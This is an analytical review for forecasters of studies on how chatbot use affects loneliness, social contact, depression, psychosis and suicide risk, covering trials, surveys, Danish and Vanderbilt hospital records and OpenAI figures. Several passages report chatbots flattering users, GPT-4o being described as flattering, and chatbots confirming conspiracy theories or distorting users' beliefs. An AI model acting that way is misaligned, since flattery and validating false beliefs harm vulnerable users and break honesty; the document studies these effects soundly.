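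At the end of the study, people who had used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had used the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent about as much time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The flattering chatbot seems to have changed the standard they judged their friends by. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, but users of the flattering one felt only 0.13 points better understood by people.

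In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected to work harder to be understood (0.18 SD) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). People who feel they have talked enough have less reason to call a friend, but the team only measured expectations and didn't check whether anyone made fewer calls.

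The experiments offer less support for the idea that chatbots turn people against their friends. In another test, with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single conversation with the flattering chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot, and they were no less willing to see that person's side. Repeated conversations could still have these effects.

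The 0.20 SD is a difference between two kinds of chatbot. None of these results show the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one, because the team asked about social satisfaction every week but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The difference can help forecast what would happen if chatbots became more or less flattering. Its size in practice depends on where commercial chatbots fall between the validating and neutral versions. An ordinary model's replies contained validating language, which the researchers had to edit out to make the neutral version.

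*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had chosen it at first. Shi and colleagues also analysed the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, and found that preferences moved towards AI and away from people only when the conversations became personal. The assigned topic had no significant effect on contact with people in that trial, so a change in stated preference may not change behaviour, at least within a month.

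### Companion chatbots

The longest study of contact, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were one standard deviation (SD) more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent, on average, 0.14 to 0.17 SD less time with others in person, depending on whether the study measured engagement by intensity of use, use for companionship, or self-disclosure. People who spent less time with others in turn had lower wellbeing.

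The paper's title presents chatbot use as reducing human contact and thereby lowering wellbeing, but the data can't establish that chatbot use reduces contact. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they don't know whether it had fallen. A student who moved to a new city between the surveys might see fewer people and use Character.AI more as a result. Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later once the team accounted for earlier wellbeing and later engagement.

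About 95% of the participants who didn't return had left the recruitment website altogether, which makes their loss less worrying. However, people with higher wellbeing and people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. The team corrected for measured differences like these, but unmeasured ones could still bias the results.

Even if every association in the study were causal, the effect on wellbeing would be small. One standard deviation more engagement would reduce in-person time by about 0.17 SD, and each standard deviation of in-person time would raise wellbeing by about 0.15 SD. Wellbeing would therefore fall by about 0.03 SD, close to the 0.02 SD that the team estimated for this path. An effect this small can be very hard to detect even when the loss of contact is easy to detect.

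In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a score covering belonging and satisfaction with one's social life) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

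However, only 155 people finished the trial, so it had only about a one in ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD. It is evidence against a harm of 0.5 SD, but very little evidence against the effect found in the American deactivation experiment.

Replika users scored higher on a measure of wanting to connect with people after one and two weeks, but not after three. The measure covered whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a higher score could mean either that the chatbot encouraged them to socialise or that they felt more alone. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships. But Guingrich and Graziano could not assign people to see it that way, so the people who liked Replika most may simply have rated it higher on everything.

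### Why the studies seem to disagree

Another small trial shows that the estimated loss depends heavily on what the chatbot replaces. For two weeks, 296 first-year university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and improved students' moods more than journaling did, but it did not reduce loneliness any more than journaling. Students in the human and chatbot groups both exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, so the number of messages does not explain the human partners' advantage.

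The same trial supports the conclusion that chatbots are worse than strangers or that they are harmless, depending on what the chatbot replaces. A user who talked to Sam instead of a fellow student would have lost the benefit of that contact, but one who talked to Sam instead of writing in a journal would have lost nothing that the study could detect. The researchers warn that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier, and that more isolated people might benefit from them.

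| Study | What it compared | Length | Contact with people | Loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Stopping AI for 14 days or one day | 2 weeks, plus a follow-up 2 weeks later | More after stopping | Less lonely after stopping; no clear change in wellbeing |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations with AI or usual behaviour | 4 weeks | More dinners alone with AI | Lonelier and less satisfied with AI |
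| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | No clear difference | Less satisfied with social interactions; no worse mood |
| Zhang and colleagues | More and less engaged Character.AI users | 1 year | Less among more engaged users | Lower wellbeing among more engaged users |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No clear effect on relationships | No clear effect on loneliness |
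| UBC | A student, a chatbot or a journal | 2 weeks | Not an outcome | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |

The deactivation experiment comes closest to the counterfactual that a forecast needs, because participants chose what to do instead. Comparisons with word games and journals help isolate the effects specific to a chatbot, but few people who gave up ChatGPT would take up either activity.

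The studies also differ in whether participants had chosen to use AI in the way the researchers tested. The ChatGPT users had, while researchers in the French trial asked people to have personal conversations every day, whether or not they normally would. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that people who choose AI for support have a better experience with it than people who don't. The effect on willing users could therefore be better than the French estimate, or worse if they find it easier to let a chatbot replace their friends.

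Differences in outcomes between the two trials explain less than they seem to, because the smaller American trial measured effects on wellbeing too imprecisely. The French trial found lower life satisfaction and more depressed feelings, while the American one found an effect on loneliness but no significant change in wellbeing. However, the American trial's 95% interval for wellbeing at follow-up ran from roughly 0.06 SD worse to 0.19 SD better after a break from AI, which easily includes an effect of the size that the French trial could detect.

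### A working range

A forecaster could start with the deactivation experiment's 0.10 SD and then discount it. The p-value implies a standard error (the uncertainty from sampling) of about 0.045 SD. Expectations, dropout and the difference between stopping and starting could each bias the result, and it seems reasonable to allow another 0.06 SD of uncertainty for them. Because the two uncertainties come from separate sources, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.075 SD.

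Before seeing this trial, a sceptic might have expected an effect of around zero, give or take 0.15 SD, because the month-long trials of different kinds of chatbot and conversation found little effect on health. That range has a standard deviation of 0.075 SD, the same as the discounted trial's, so the two estimates get equal weight. Averaging them gives a 0.05 SD increase in loneliness, with a 95% range from a decrease of about 0.05 SD to an increase of about 0.15 SD.

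The French trial's results point in the same direction and come from a much larger sample, which makes a net benefit less likely. A reasonable working range for the effect of a month of daily assistant use on an adult is from 0.02 SD less loneliness to 0.15 SD more, with a central estimate of 0.05 SD more. The effect on in-person contact is even less certain, but a similar discount would reduce the 0.18 SD effect in the experiment to under 0.1 SD.

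In a population of a million daily users, 15% of whom would often be lonely without chatbots, that share would rise to 16.2% under the central estimate, or 12,000 more people, if loneliness follows a bell curve. The bottom of the range would mean about 5,000 fewer lonely people, and the top about 38,000 more. Without a discount to the deactivation experiment, the effect would be 0.10 SD, or about 25,000 more lonely people.

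These figures already include any comfort the chatbot provided. Participants who gave up ChatGPT lost its help and company and were also spared whatever harm it had been doing, and their loneliness still fell on average. A forecaster who subtracted a separate benefit for the same users would count that benefit twice. However, few people in the experiment relied on a chatbot for company, and those who did could have become lonelier without it even though average loneliness fell.

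The range is for loneliness and shouldn't be used unchanged to calculate depression. The Character.AI associations suggest that only a small part of any lost contact appears as lower wellbeing, while the French trial found harm to both. Until someone measures the conversion directly, a forecaster should keep loneliness as a separate outcome.

### Beyond the first month

None of the randomised trials lasted longer than four weeks, not counting follow-ups after the chatbot use or the break had ended. Over several years, the effect could grow as friendships lapse, or shrink as people notice that they miss their friends and make more effort to see them. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, which is weak evidence that it grows over time, but this could reflect who signed up first. A forecaster extending the range to five years should widen it at both ends, and more at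 the top, because a friendship takes longer to replace than a missed phone call.

The trials also don't measure effects on people who don't use chatbots. When a woman asks a chatbot about her boiler instead of phoning her father, he loses a call too, even if he has never used a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility in their discussion. If a million users each had one fewer conversation a week, each with a different non-user, an estimate based only on users would miss half of the people affected, though some non-users may be glad to answer fewer questions.

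As more people use chatbots, experiments on individuals could also become worse at predicting effects on the population. A person who gives up AI today can start asking colleagues for help again, but that won't make colleagues who still have ChatGPT ask for help in return. To measure this lost contact, researchers would have to assign whole offices or groups of friends to stop together, and none of these trials did.

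## Estimating benefits for people with little other support

A chatbot can take the place of a friend or therapist only for someone who has one. A woman who asks a chatbot about her boiler instead of phoning her father misses a conversation with him, but a man who has just moved to a town where he knows nobody may have had no one to call. Suppose an hour with a chatbot lowers a worried person's distress by 2 points on some scale, an hour with a friend lowers it by 3, and an hour alone doesn't change it. The chatbot then leaves someone who would have called a friend 1 point worse off and someone who would have sat alone 2 points better off, even if both have the same conversation with it.

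For many people, a therapist is not a realistic alternative to a chatbot. Dartmouth researcher Nicholas Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But some people on waiting lists still have support. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) tested Wysa, a self-help chatbot with a library of prewritten content, on patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Patients with and without Wysa had nearly six therapy sessions on average over the 12 weeks, so the trial in effect compared Wysa plus therapy with therapy alone. PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.6 points in both groups. Only 46 people completed the trial, so it could have missed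 a benefit or harm of almost 3 points.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that Jacobson's lab has been developing since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 American adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot sent its users daily prompts for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

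Among Therabot users, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, all significantly more than among people on the waiting list. These percentages compare users before and after treatment, but a forecaster needs the difference between users and the waiting list. People often volunteer for treatment when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month or two later anyway. If depressive symptoms on the waiting list had fallen by 20%, Therabot would account for only 31 of the 51 percentage points.

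Studies without a comparison group can't make this correction. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used another mental health chatbot, and their depression fell by 0.93 SD within ten weeks. In trials with a comparison group, the benefit is usually about half that or less.

Almost 75% of the Therabot group had no other treatment, so the trial provides some evidence about people without professional care. But participants had a form of supervision that ChatGPT users lack. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies such as medical advice. At that rate, a million equally unwell users would need about 140,000 safety interventions. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, said afterwards that "no generative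 AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

The researchers also trained Therabot on dialogues that follow established methods of therapy. Someone who confides in a general chatbot may get good advice, but no clinician will notice if the advice is bad. The Therabot result therefore applies to a supervised treatment, and a general chatbot could help less or even do harm.

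### Comparisons with group therapy and ChatGPT

Two trials from 2026 compared a mental health chatbot with another intervention. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*). Kuta, Novak and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks (*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*).

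| Trial | Comparison | Depression (PHQ-9) | Anxiety (GAD-7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoshani and colleagues | Kai or waiting list | 0.37 SD better with Kai | 0.43 SD better with Kai |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Kai or group therapy | 0.13 SD better with Kai, not significant after correction | 0.43 SD better with Kai |
| Kuta and colleagues | Therapy chatbot or neither | 0.47 SD better with the chatbot | 0.37 SD better, not significant |
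| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT or neither | 0.44 SD better with ChatGPT | 0.27 SD better, not significant |
| Kuta and colleagues | Therapy chatbot or ChatGPT | No clear difference | No clear difference |

About half of Kai's advantage over the waiting list on depression came from waiting-list students getting worse. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* notes that the trial took place during prolonged security tensions in Israel. Kai may have protected students from some of the strain. Comparing only Kai users' scores before and after the trial would have understated the benefit, though the same comparison probably overstates Therabot's.

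Kai outperformed group therapy on anxiety, but the therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety, which rose by 1.2 points in both the therapy group and the waiting-list group. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai outperformed it only slightly on that measure. Kai also had clinicians who reviewed messages that suggested acute distress. The paper describes the trial as preregistered, but it was registered a month after data collection began.

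A forecaster should also avoid counting this trial twice. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports almost identical results for 995 students over the same months and appears to describe the same trial.

The ChatGPT result is more relevant to ordinary use. Kuta and colleagues asked the ChatGPT group to talk to it for at least ten minutes, three times a week, about whatever was bothering them. The group's PHQ-9 scores improved, but a second depression questionnaire showed a difference of only 0.12 SD, which was not significant. The groups were also too small to show whether ChatGPT was as good as the therapy chatbot.

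In the French trial, by contrast, people who had daily personal conversations with AI reported more depressed feelings. Both results could be right. The French researchers asked adults to talk to AI whether or not they normally would. Many of Kuta's volunteers probably wanted help, since the team recruited them through adverts and a wellbeing app. But the French trial was more than 80 times as large, so it should count for much more in an estimate for the average adult. Much of the smaller trial's result could be due to chance or to volunteers expecting to feel better.

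### What the pooled trials add

Reviews that pool many trials have found similar benefits for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a benefit of 0.40 SD across ten studies, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found 0.41 SD among university students in three comparisons with little or no treatment. Their estimates for anxiety differ widely, at 0.03 and 0.44 SD respectively. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a benefit of 0.35 SD for distress of all kinds among adolescents and young adults across 21 studies.

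Effects vary widely around these averages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 trials of chatbots that generate their own replies and found an average benefit of 0.30 SD. The true effect in a new setting would probably fall between 0.85 SD worse and 1.67 SD better (the prediction interval). They judged none of the trials to have a low risk of bias.

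If much of the benefit came from expecting to improve or from having something to do, it should be smaller when the comparison group also gets an activity. There is too little evidence to tell whether it is. In Zhang and colleagues' review, the benefit was 0.20 SD larger against passive comparison groups than active ones, but the standard error was 0.25 SD. The review of university students found only two comparisons with another conversational program, and their combined result was compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The label "active" is also loose. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* applies it to groups that received their usual treatment, a psychological placebo, or another therapy.

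A forecaster could start from the 0.4 SD benefit for depression when estimating the effect on a distressed adult with little other support who uses a general assistant for a month or two. Halving it would allow for waiting-list control groups, participants' expectations and unpublished disappointing results, and halving it again would allow for unsupervised and less regular use. That leaves a benefit of 0.1 SD, with a range from perhaps 0.1 SD worse to 0.3 SD better. Both halvings are guesses, and results from a large trial of ordinary assistants in this group should replace them.

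### How long relief from loneliness lasts

The evidence on loneliness covers much shorter periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), online participants spent 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness on a 100-point scale fell by 6.8 points after talking to the chatbot and by 7.1 after talking to another participant. It fell by 3.1 points after watching YouTube, a change that was not statistically significant, and rose by 4.9 after doing nothing.

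The chatbot seems to have done about as well as a stranger, but each of those groups had only about 50 people, so a real difference of six points could have gone undetected. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't firmly show that the chatbot was better than YouTube. In the two-week trial with students, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness but talking to a chatbot did not, which suggests that a chatbot that does as well as a stranger after 15 minutes may not do as well over a longer period.

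In another experiment, people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group only answered a daily loneliness survey. Chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 points before each session and 30.7 after it. The comparison group's average works out at about 36, so users seem to have started each session about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. The *Journal of Consumer Research* version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) describes the reductions as "momentary".

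Momentary relief can be worth having, but a forecaster has to account for how long it lasts. If the daily drop of 0.20 SD lasted for two of a person's 16 waking hours, it would lower their average loneliness over the day by 0.025 SD. That is half the 0.05 SD increase in the working estimate for daily assistant use.

The benefit also depended on the chatbot's manner. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a session with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after one with an assistant instructed not to give emotional replies. Commercial assistants are warmer than the assistant in this experiment, so their effect may fall in between.

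### Whether chatbots replace professional care

A chatbot that makes someone feel better in the moment could lead them to put off seeing a doctor, or it could encourage them to see one. According to the panel in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly with reliable resources when users disclose distress, although one panellist stressed that there is "absolutely no consensus" that chatbots can replace therapy.

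In Allem and colleagues' survey of young adults, people who used AI for mental health were more likely than others to talk to friends and family about some problems, but not more likely to seek professional help. People who talk readily about their feelings may talk to both friends and chatbots, and people with worse problems have more reason to talk to anyone. Either would produce the result about friends and family even if chatbots changed nothing. The survey doesn't establish that chatbots encourage people to open up to friends, or that they have no effect on professional care.

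Chatbots could even have kept some people from professional help without changing the survey result. Suppose there are 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users. The users are more distressed, so without chatbots 300 of them would have seen a professional, compared with 200 of the non-users. If chatbots led 100 of those 300 users not to see one, a survey would find no difference between the groups, with 200 people in care in each, although 100 people had missed out on care. If the two groups were equally distressed to begin with, the same survey result would mean that chatbots had no net effect on care.

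Random assignment would avoid this problem. In Meinert and colleagues' trial, patients with Wysa had an average of 5.7 therapy sessions and patients without it had 5.9, so there is no sign that the chatbot kept people away. But with 46 patients, the trial was too small to rule out a drop of two sessions per patient. These patients had also already asked for therapy or been referred, and the greater worry is about people who never get that far. Researchers could study them by offering a chatbot to a random half of a large group of distressed people with no therapist, then comparing how many in each half book an appointment over the next year.

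### The break-even share

If chatbots harm people who have other support and help people who have none, the average effect depends on how many users are in each group. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year of chatbot use worsens depression scores by 0.04 SD among supported users and improves them by 0.12 SD among unsupported users. If a share *s* of users is unsupported, the average improvement is:

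0.12 × *s* − 0.04 × (1 − *s*)

The average effect is zero when *s* = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12), or 25%. It is harmful below that share and beneficial above it. In general, the break-even share is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit.

| Harm to supported users | Benefit to unsupported users | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 SD | 0.12 SD | 25% |
| 0.04 SD | 0.06 SD | 40% |
| 0.02 SD | 0.12 SD | 14% |

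The forecast has to use unsupported people's share of users, not their share of the population. Suppose 15% of adults have no support, and 40% of them use a chatbot for personal matters, compared with 20% of everyone else. Unsupported people then make up 26% of users, just above the break-even share. A forecaster who used 15% instead would predict a net harm.

The break-even share is also different when we count cases of illness instead of averaging scores. Say 30% of unsupported users would have probable depression without the chatbot, compared with 8% of supported users. More of the unsupported users are near the threshold, so a shift of a given size moves more of them across it. If scores follow a bell curve, the chatbot lowers the rate of probable depression by 4.0 percentage points among unsupported users and raises it by 0.6 among supported users. The total number of cases then stays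 the same when only 13% of users are unsupported. If 20% were unsupported, chatbots would make the average score slightly worse but reduce the number of people with probable depression.

There may be no break-even point if chatbots help both groups. In the Kai trial, the benefit for anxiety was 0.55 SD among students with low social support and 0.43 SD among those with high support. Loneliness made a bigger difference, with a benefit for depression of 0.41 SD among the loneliest students and 0.24 SD among the least lonely. But every student in the trial was distressed and had no therapist, so even those with high support had more to gain than a typical ChatGPT user.

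If a forecaster splits users into these groups, the size-weighted average of their effects must still equal the working estimate for all users, a 0.05 SD increase in loneliness. For example, if a fifth of users have little support and become 0.10 SD less lonely, the rest must become almost 0.09 SD lonelier on average.

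## Estimating rare and severe harms

Trials are too small to measure effects on psychosis or suicide, so forecasters have to rely on hospital records, surveys, individual cases and companies' counts of worrying conversations. Nearly all of this evidence is about people who were ill and used a chatbot, whether or not they would have been just as ill without it.

### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, meaning attachment at the expense of their relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Some users fit more than one category, so the share who fit at least one is lower than the three estimates'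 sum of 0.37%.

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The 0.15% figure is the share of users who show explicit signs, while the 0.05% figure is the share of messages that contain explicit or implicit signs. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't give the number of such messages per distressed user.

News reports soon converted the percentages into numbers of people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society calculated that 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. Futurism's *By the Numbers* put the number of people confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, which is twice 0.15% of 800 million. Adding the emotional attachment figure to the suicide figure gives 2.4 million. Futurism also described the 560,000 as people who may be experiencing "AI psychosis",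 but OpenAI had counted signs of psychosis whatever their cause. The 560,000 would include, for example, a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and asks ChatGPT about the voices he hears.

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer rates for all users. Its February update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), describes new safety features and tests but gives no rates. The company released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), but a rate for teenagers would not be a substitute for a rate for all users. Applying the 2025 rates to the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026 gives 840,000 and 1.8 million people. This assumes that the rates stayed the same while the number of users grew by half and the models changed.

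In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its own standards in sensitive conversations. This estimate measures the quality of replies, and nobody has measured how many users fared better as a result. A forecaster who cut an estimate of harm by 65% on this basis would be assuming that harm is proportional to the number of bad replies, and that the replies that fall short of OpenAI's standards are the ones that do damage.

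### Comparing the figures with base rates

About 1.5% to 3.5% of people have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives, and more people have an isolated psychotic symptom. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's users have a psychotic or bipolar disorder, and one in 14 of those people writes something that reveals it in a given week. That would produce the 0.07% that OpenAI reported even if ChatGPT had never worsened anyone's mental health.

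The suicide figure is also unsurprising. SAMHSA estimates that 2.3 million American adults, nearly 0.9% of all adults, attempted suicide in 2025, and more people make plans than attempt. If 2% of people made a plan during the year and each had it in mind for four weeks, about 0.15% of people would have a plan in mind in any given week.

These comparisons don't rule out harm from ChatGPT. Many people who are planning suicide never tell a chatbot, so the share of users with such plans could be well above 0.15%. Conversations with ChatGPT could also have contributed to some of those plans or led some people to abandon them.

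Multiplying the weekly share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania by 52 gives a yearly share of 3.6%, which is more than the share of people who ever have a psychotic disorder. This figure is too high because it counts people again in each week they are flagged. For a stable group of users, the yearly share is 3.6% divided by the average number of weeks per year that each flagged person is flagged. If that average is two weeks, 1.8% of users are flagged at some point in the year, and if it is ten weeks, 0.36% are. OpenAI has not published the average.

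### Why most of the flags could be wrong

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. When real cases are very rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the detection system makes few mistakes. The system might flag a novelist writing in the voice of a paranoid narrator or a woman describing her brother's delusions.

Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 240 of the 300 real cases and about 500 people without these signs. The total would be about 740 people, or 0.074% of users, which is close to the figure OpenAI published. About two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, even though the detector would classify more than 99.9% of users correctly.

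A forecaster can't conclude from this that the true share is 0.03%, because very different assumptions produce the same number of flags:

| Real cases per million users | Share of real cases found | Share of everyone else wrongly flagged | Users flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 0.05% | 740 | 68% |
| 800 | 80% | 0.01% | 740 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 0.014% | 740 | 19% |

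OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates, so its 0.07% figure is compatible with any of these rows. Clinicians could estimate the share of flags that are wrong by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Estimating the number of missed cases is much harder. In the first row, 60 missed cases are spread among more than 999,000 unflagged users, so clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 17,000 users, on average, to find one.

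False alarms also make changes over time harder to detect. If the number of real cases in the first row doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 32%. Halving the rate of false alarms would reduce flags by a third, even if the number of real cases stayed the same. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with these, and a forecaster should ignore any trend that coincides with a new version of the detector.

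### Hospital records in Tennessee

One advantage of hospital records is that a clinician has met the patient. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for notes that mentioned AI, kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to judge AI's role. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of everyone whose records they searched. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

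The count of 28 is probably too low. It includes a patient only if somebody mentioned the chatbot to a clinician and the clinician recorded it in words that the search recognised. Clinicians did not routinely ask. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, reports that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it. If the notes captured one case in ten, the real number would be 280 patients, or 0.13%, but nobody knows what share they captured. Some patients may also have been counted wrongly, since a clinician may blame ChatGPT for a delusion that would have grown anyway.

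The 0.013% rate also doesn't apply to chatbot users in general. Vanderbilt's patients were unwell enough to seek care, so they were more vulnerable than a typical user, but many of them may never have used a chatbot. The study also misses anyone who became psychotic and never saw a psychiatrist. The rate is wrong even for patients with psychosis, because the 215,712 patients include everyone treated for anxiety, depression or anything else. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be about 0.26% of that group.

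Bergson and colleagues' Vanderbilt estimate differs from OpenAI's 0.07% by a factor of five, although they write that it "converges" with OpenAI's figure. There is no reason to expect the two to agree. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and requires a judgement that a chatbot made the patient worse, whereas OpenAI's covers one week and involves no judgement about what ChatGPT did.

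The psychosis was a first episode in 17 of the 28 patients (61%), compared with three of the 17 who used AI for ordinary purposes. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, says that people whose psychosis is just starting find it confusing and "are hungry for answers". This plausibly explains why a chatbot that agrees with them could do harm at that stage, but it also describes reverse causation, in which the onset of psychosis leads people to use chatbots this way. Record-keeping may also contribute, because a clinician is more likely to ask a new patient how they have been spending their days than a patient they have known for ten years.

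The data don't fully support the article's headline. Of the cases, 61% were first episodes, but the study does not report how many first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated, so we can't tell how common such cases are among those patients.

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. The timing suggests that the model may have contributed, but more than half of the study period came after the release, and many more people were using ChatGPT by then. Clinicians had also started to hear about AI psychosis, which would make them more likely to record it. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish that the model was responsible.

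### Danish records and other estimates

A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard earlier did a similar search of more than ten million notes, looking for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients seen by psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025, PsyPost reports. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for their illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

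The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by coincidence. They include people with eating disorders who used a chatbot to count calories, people who asked about suicide, and 11 people with delusions. Those 11 are 0.02% of all patients, not far from Vanderbilt's 0.013%. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the method, but both searches depended on what clinicians happened to write down, so both percentages could be too low by a similar factor.

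The Danish team also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their diagnosis, talk through problems or find company. Nobody checked whether these patients got better, and nobody could check whether the 38 would have been well without a chatbot. Forecasters should therefore be as willing to count the apparent benefits as the apparent harms.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, used a survey to find cases that might never appear in hospital records. He asked readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, without telling them the topic beforehand. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. If each respondent had about 150 close contacts, the survey covered 623,400 people, and about one in 8,000 was affected. Chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, so Alexander treated this as a yearly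 rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

To test the method, Alexander also asked how many of the respondents' contacts were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied rates of 1.2% and 0.3%, close to the true rates of 1.3% and 0.4%. This supports the guess of 150 contacts, but respondents would know a friend's name and might not know about a delusion the friend had hidden. They might also have stretched "close to you" to include a former colleague because of a dramatic story, but they would have no reason to include one because he was called Michael.

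Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated ratings of about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude to look for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Anthropic's summary of the study puts the rate of severe potential to distort beliefs at roughly one in 1,300 conversations, or 0.08%. This is close to OpenAI's figure, but the two count different cases. Unlike OpenAI's figure, the Claude figure could include a healthy person whose conspiracy theory the chatbot had enthusiastically confirmed, and it would leave out a person with psychosis whom the chatbot had gently steered towards a doctor.

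Among Claude conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether Claude changed or whether different people started leaving ratings. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so a company that relied on user ratings to find harmful conversations would miss many of them.

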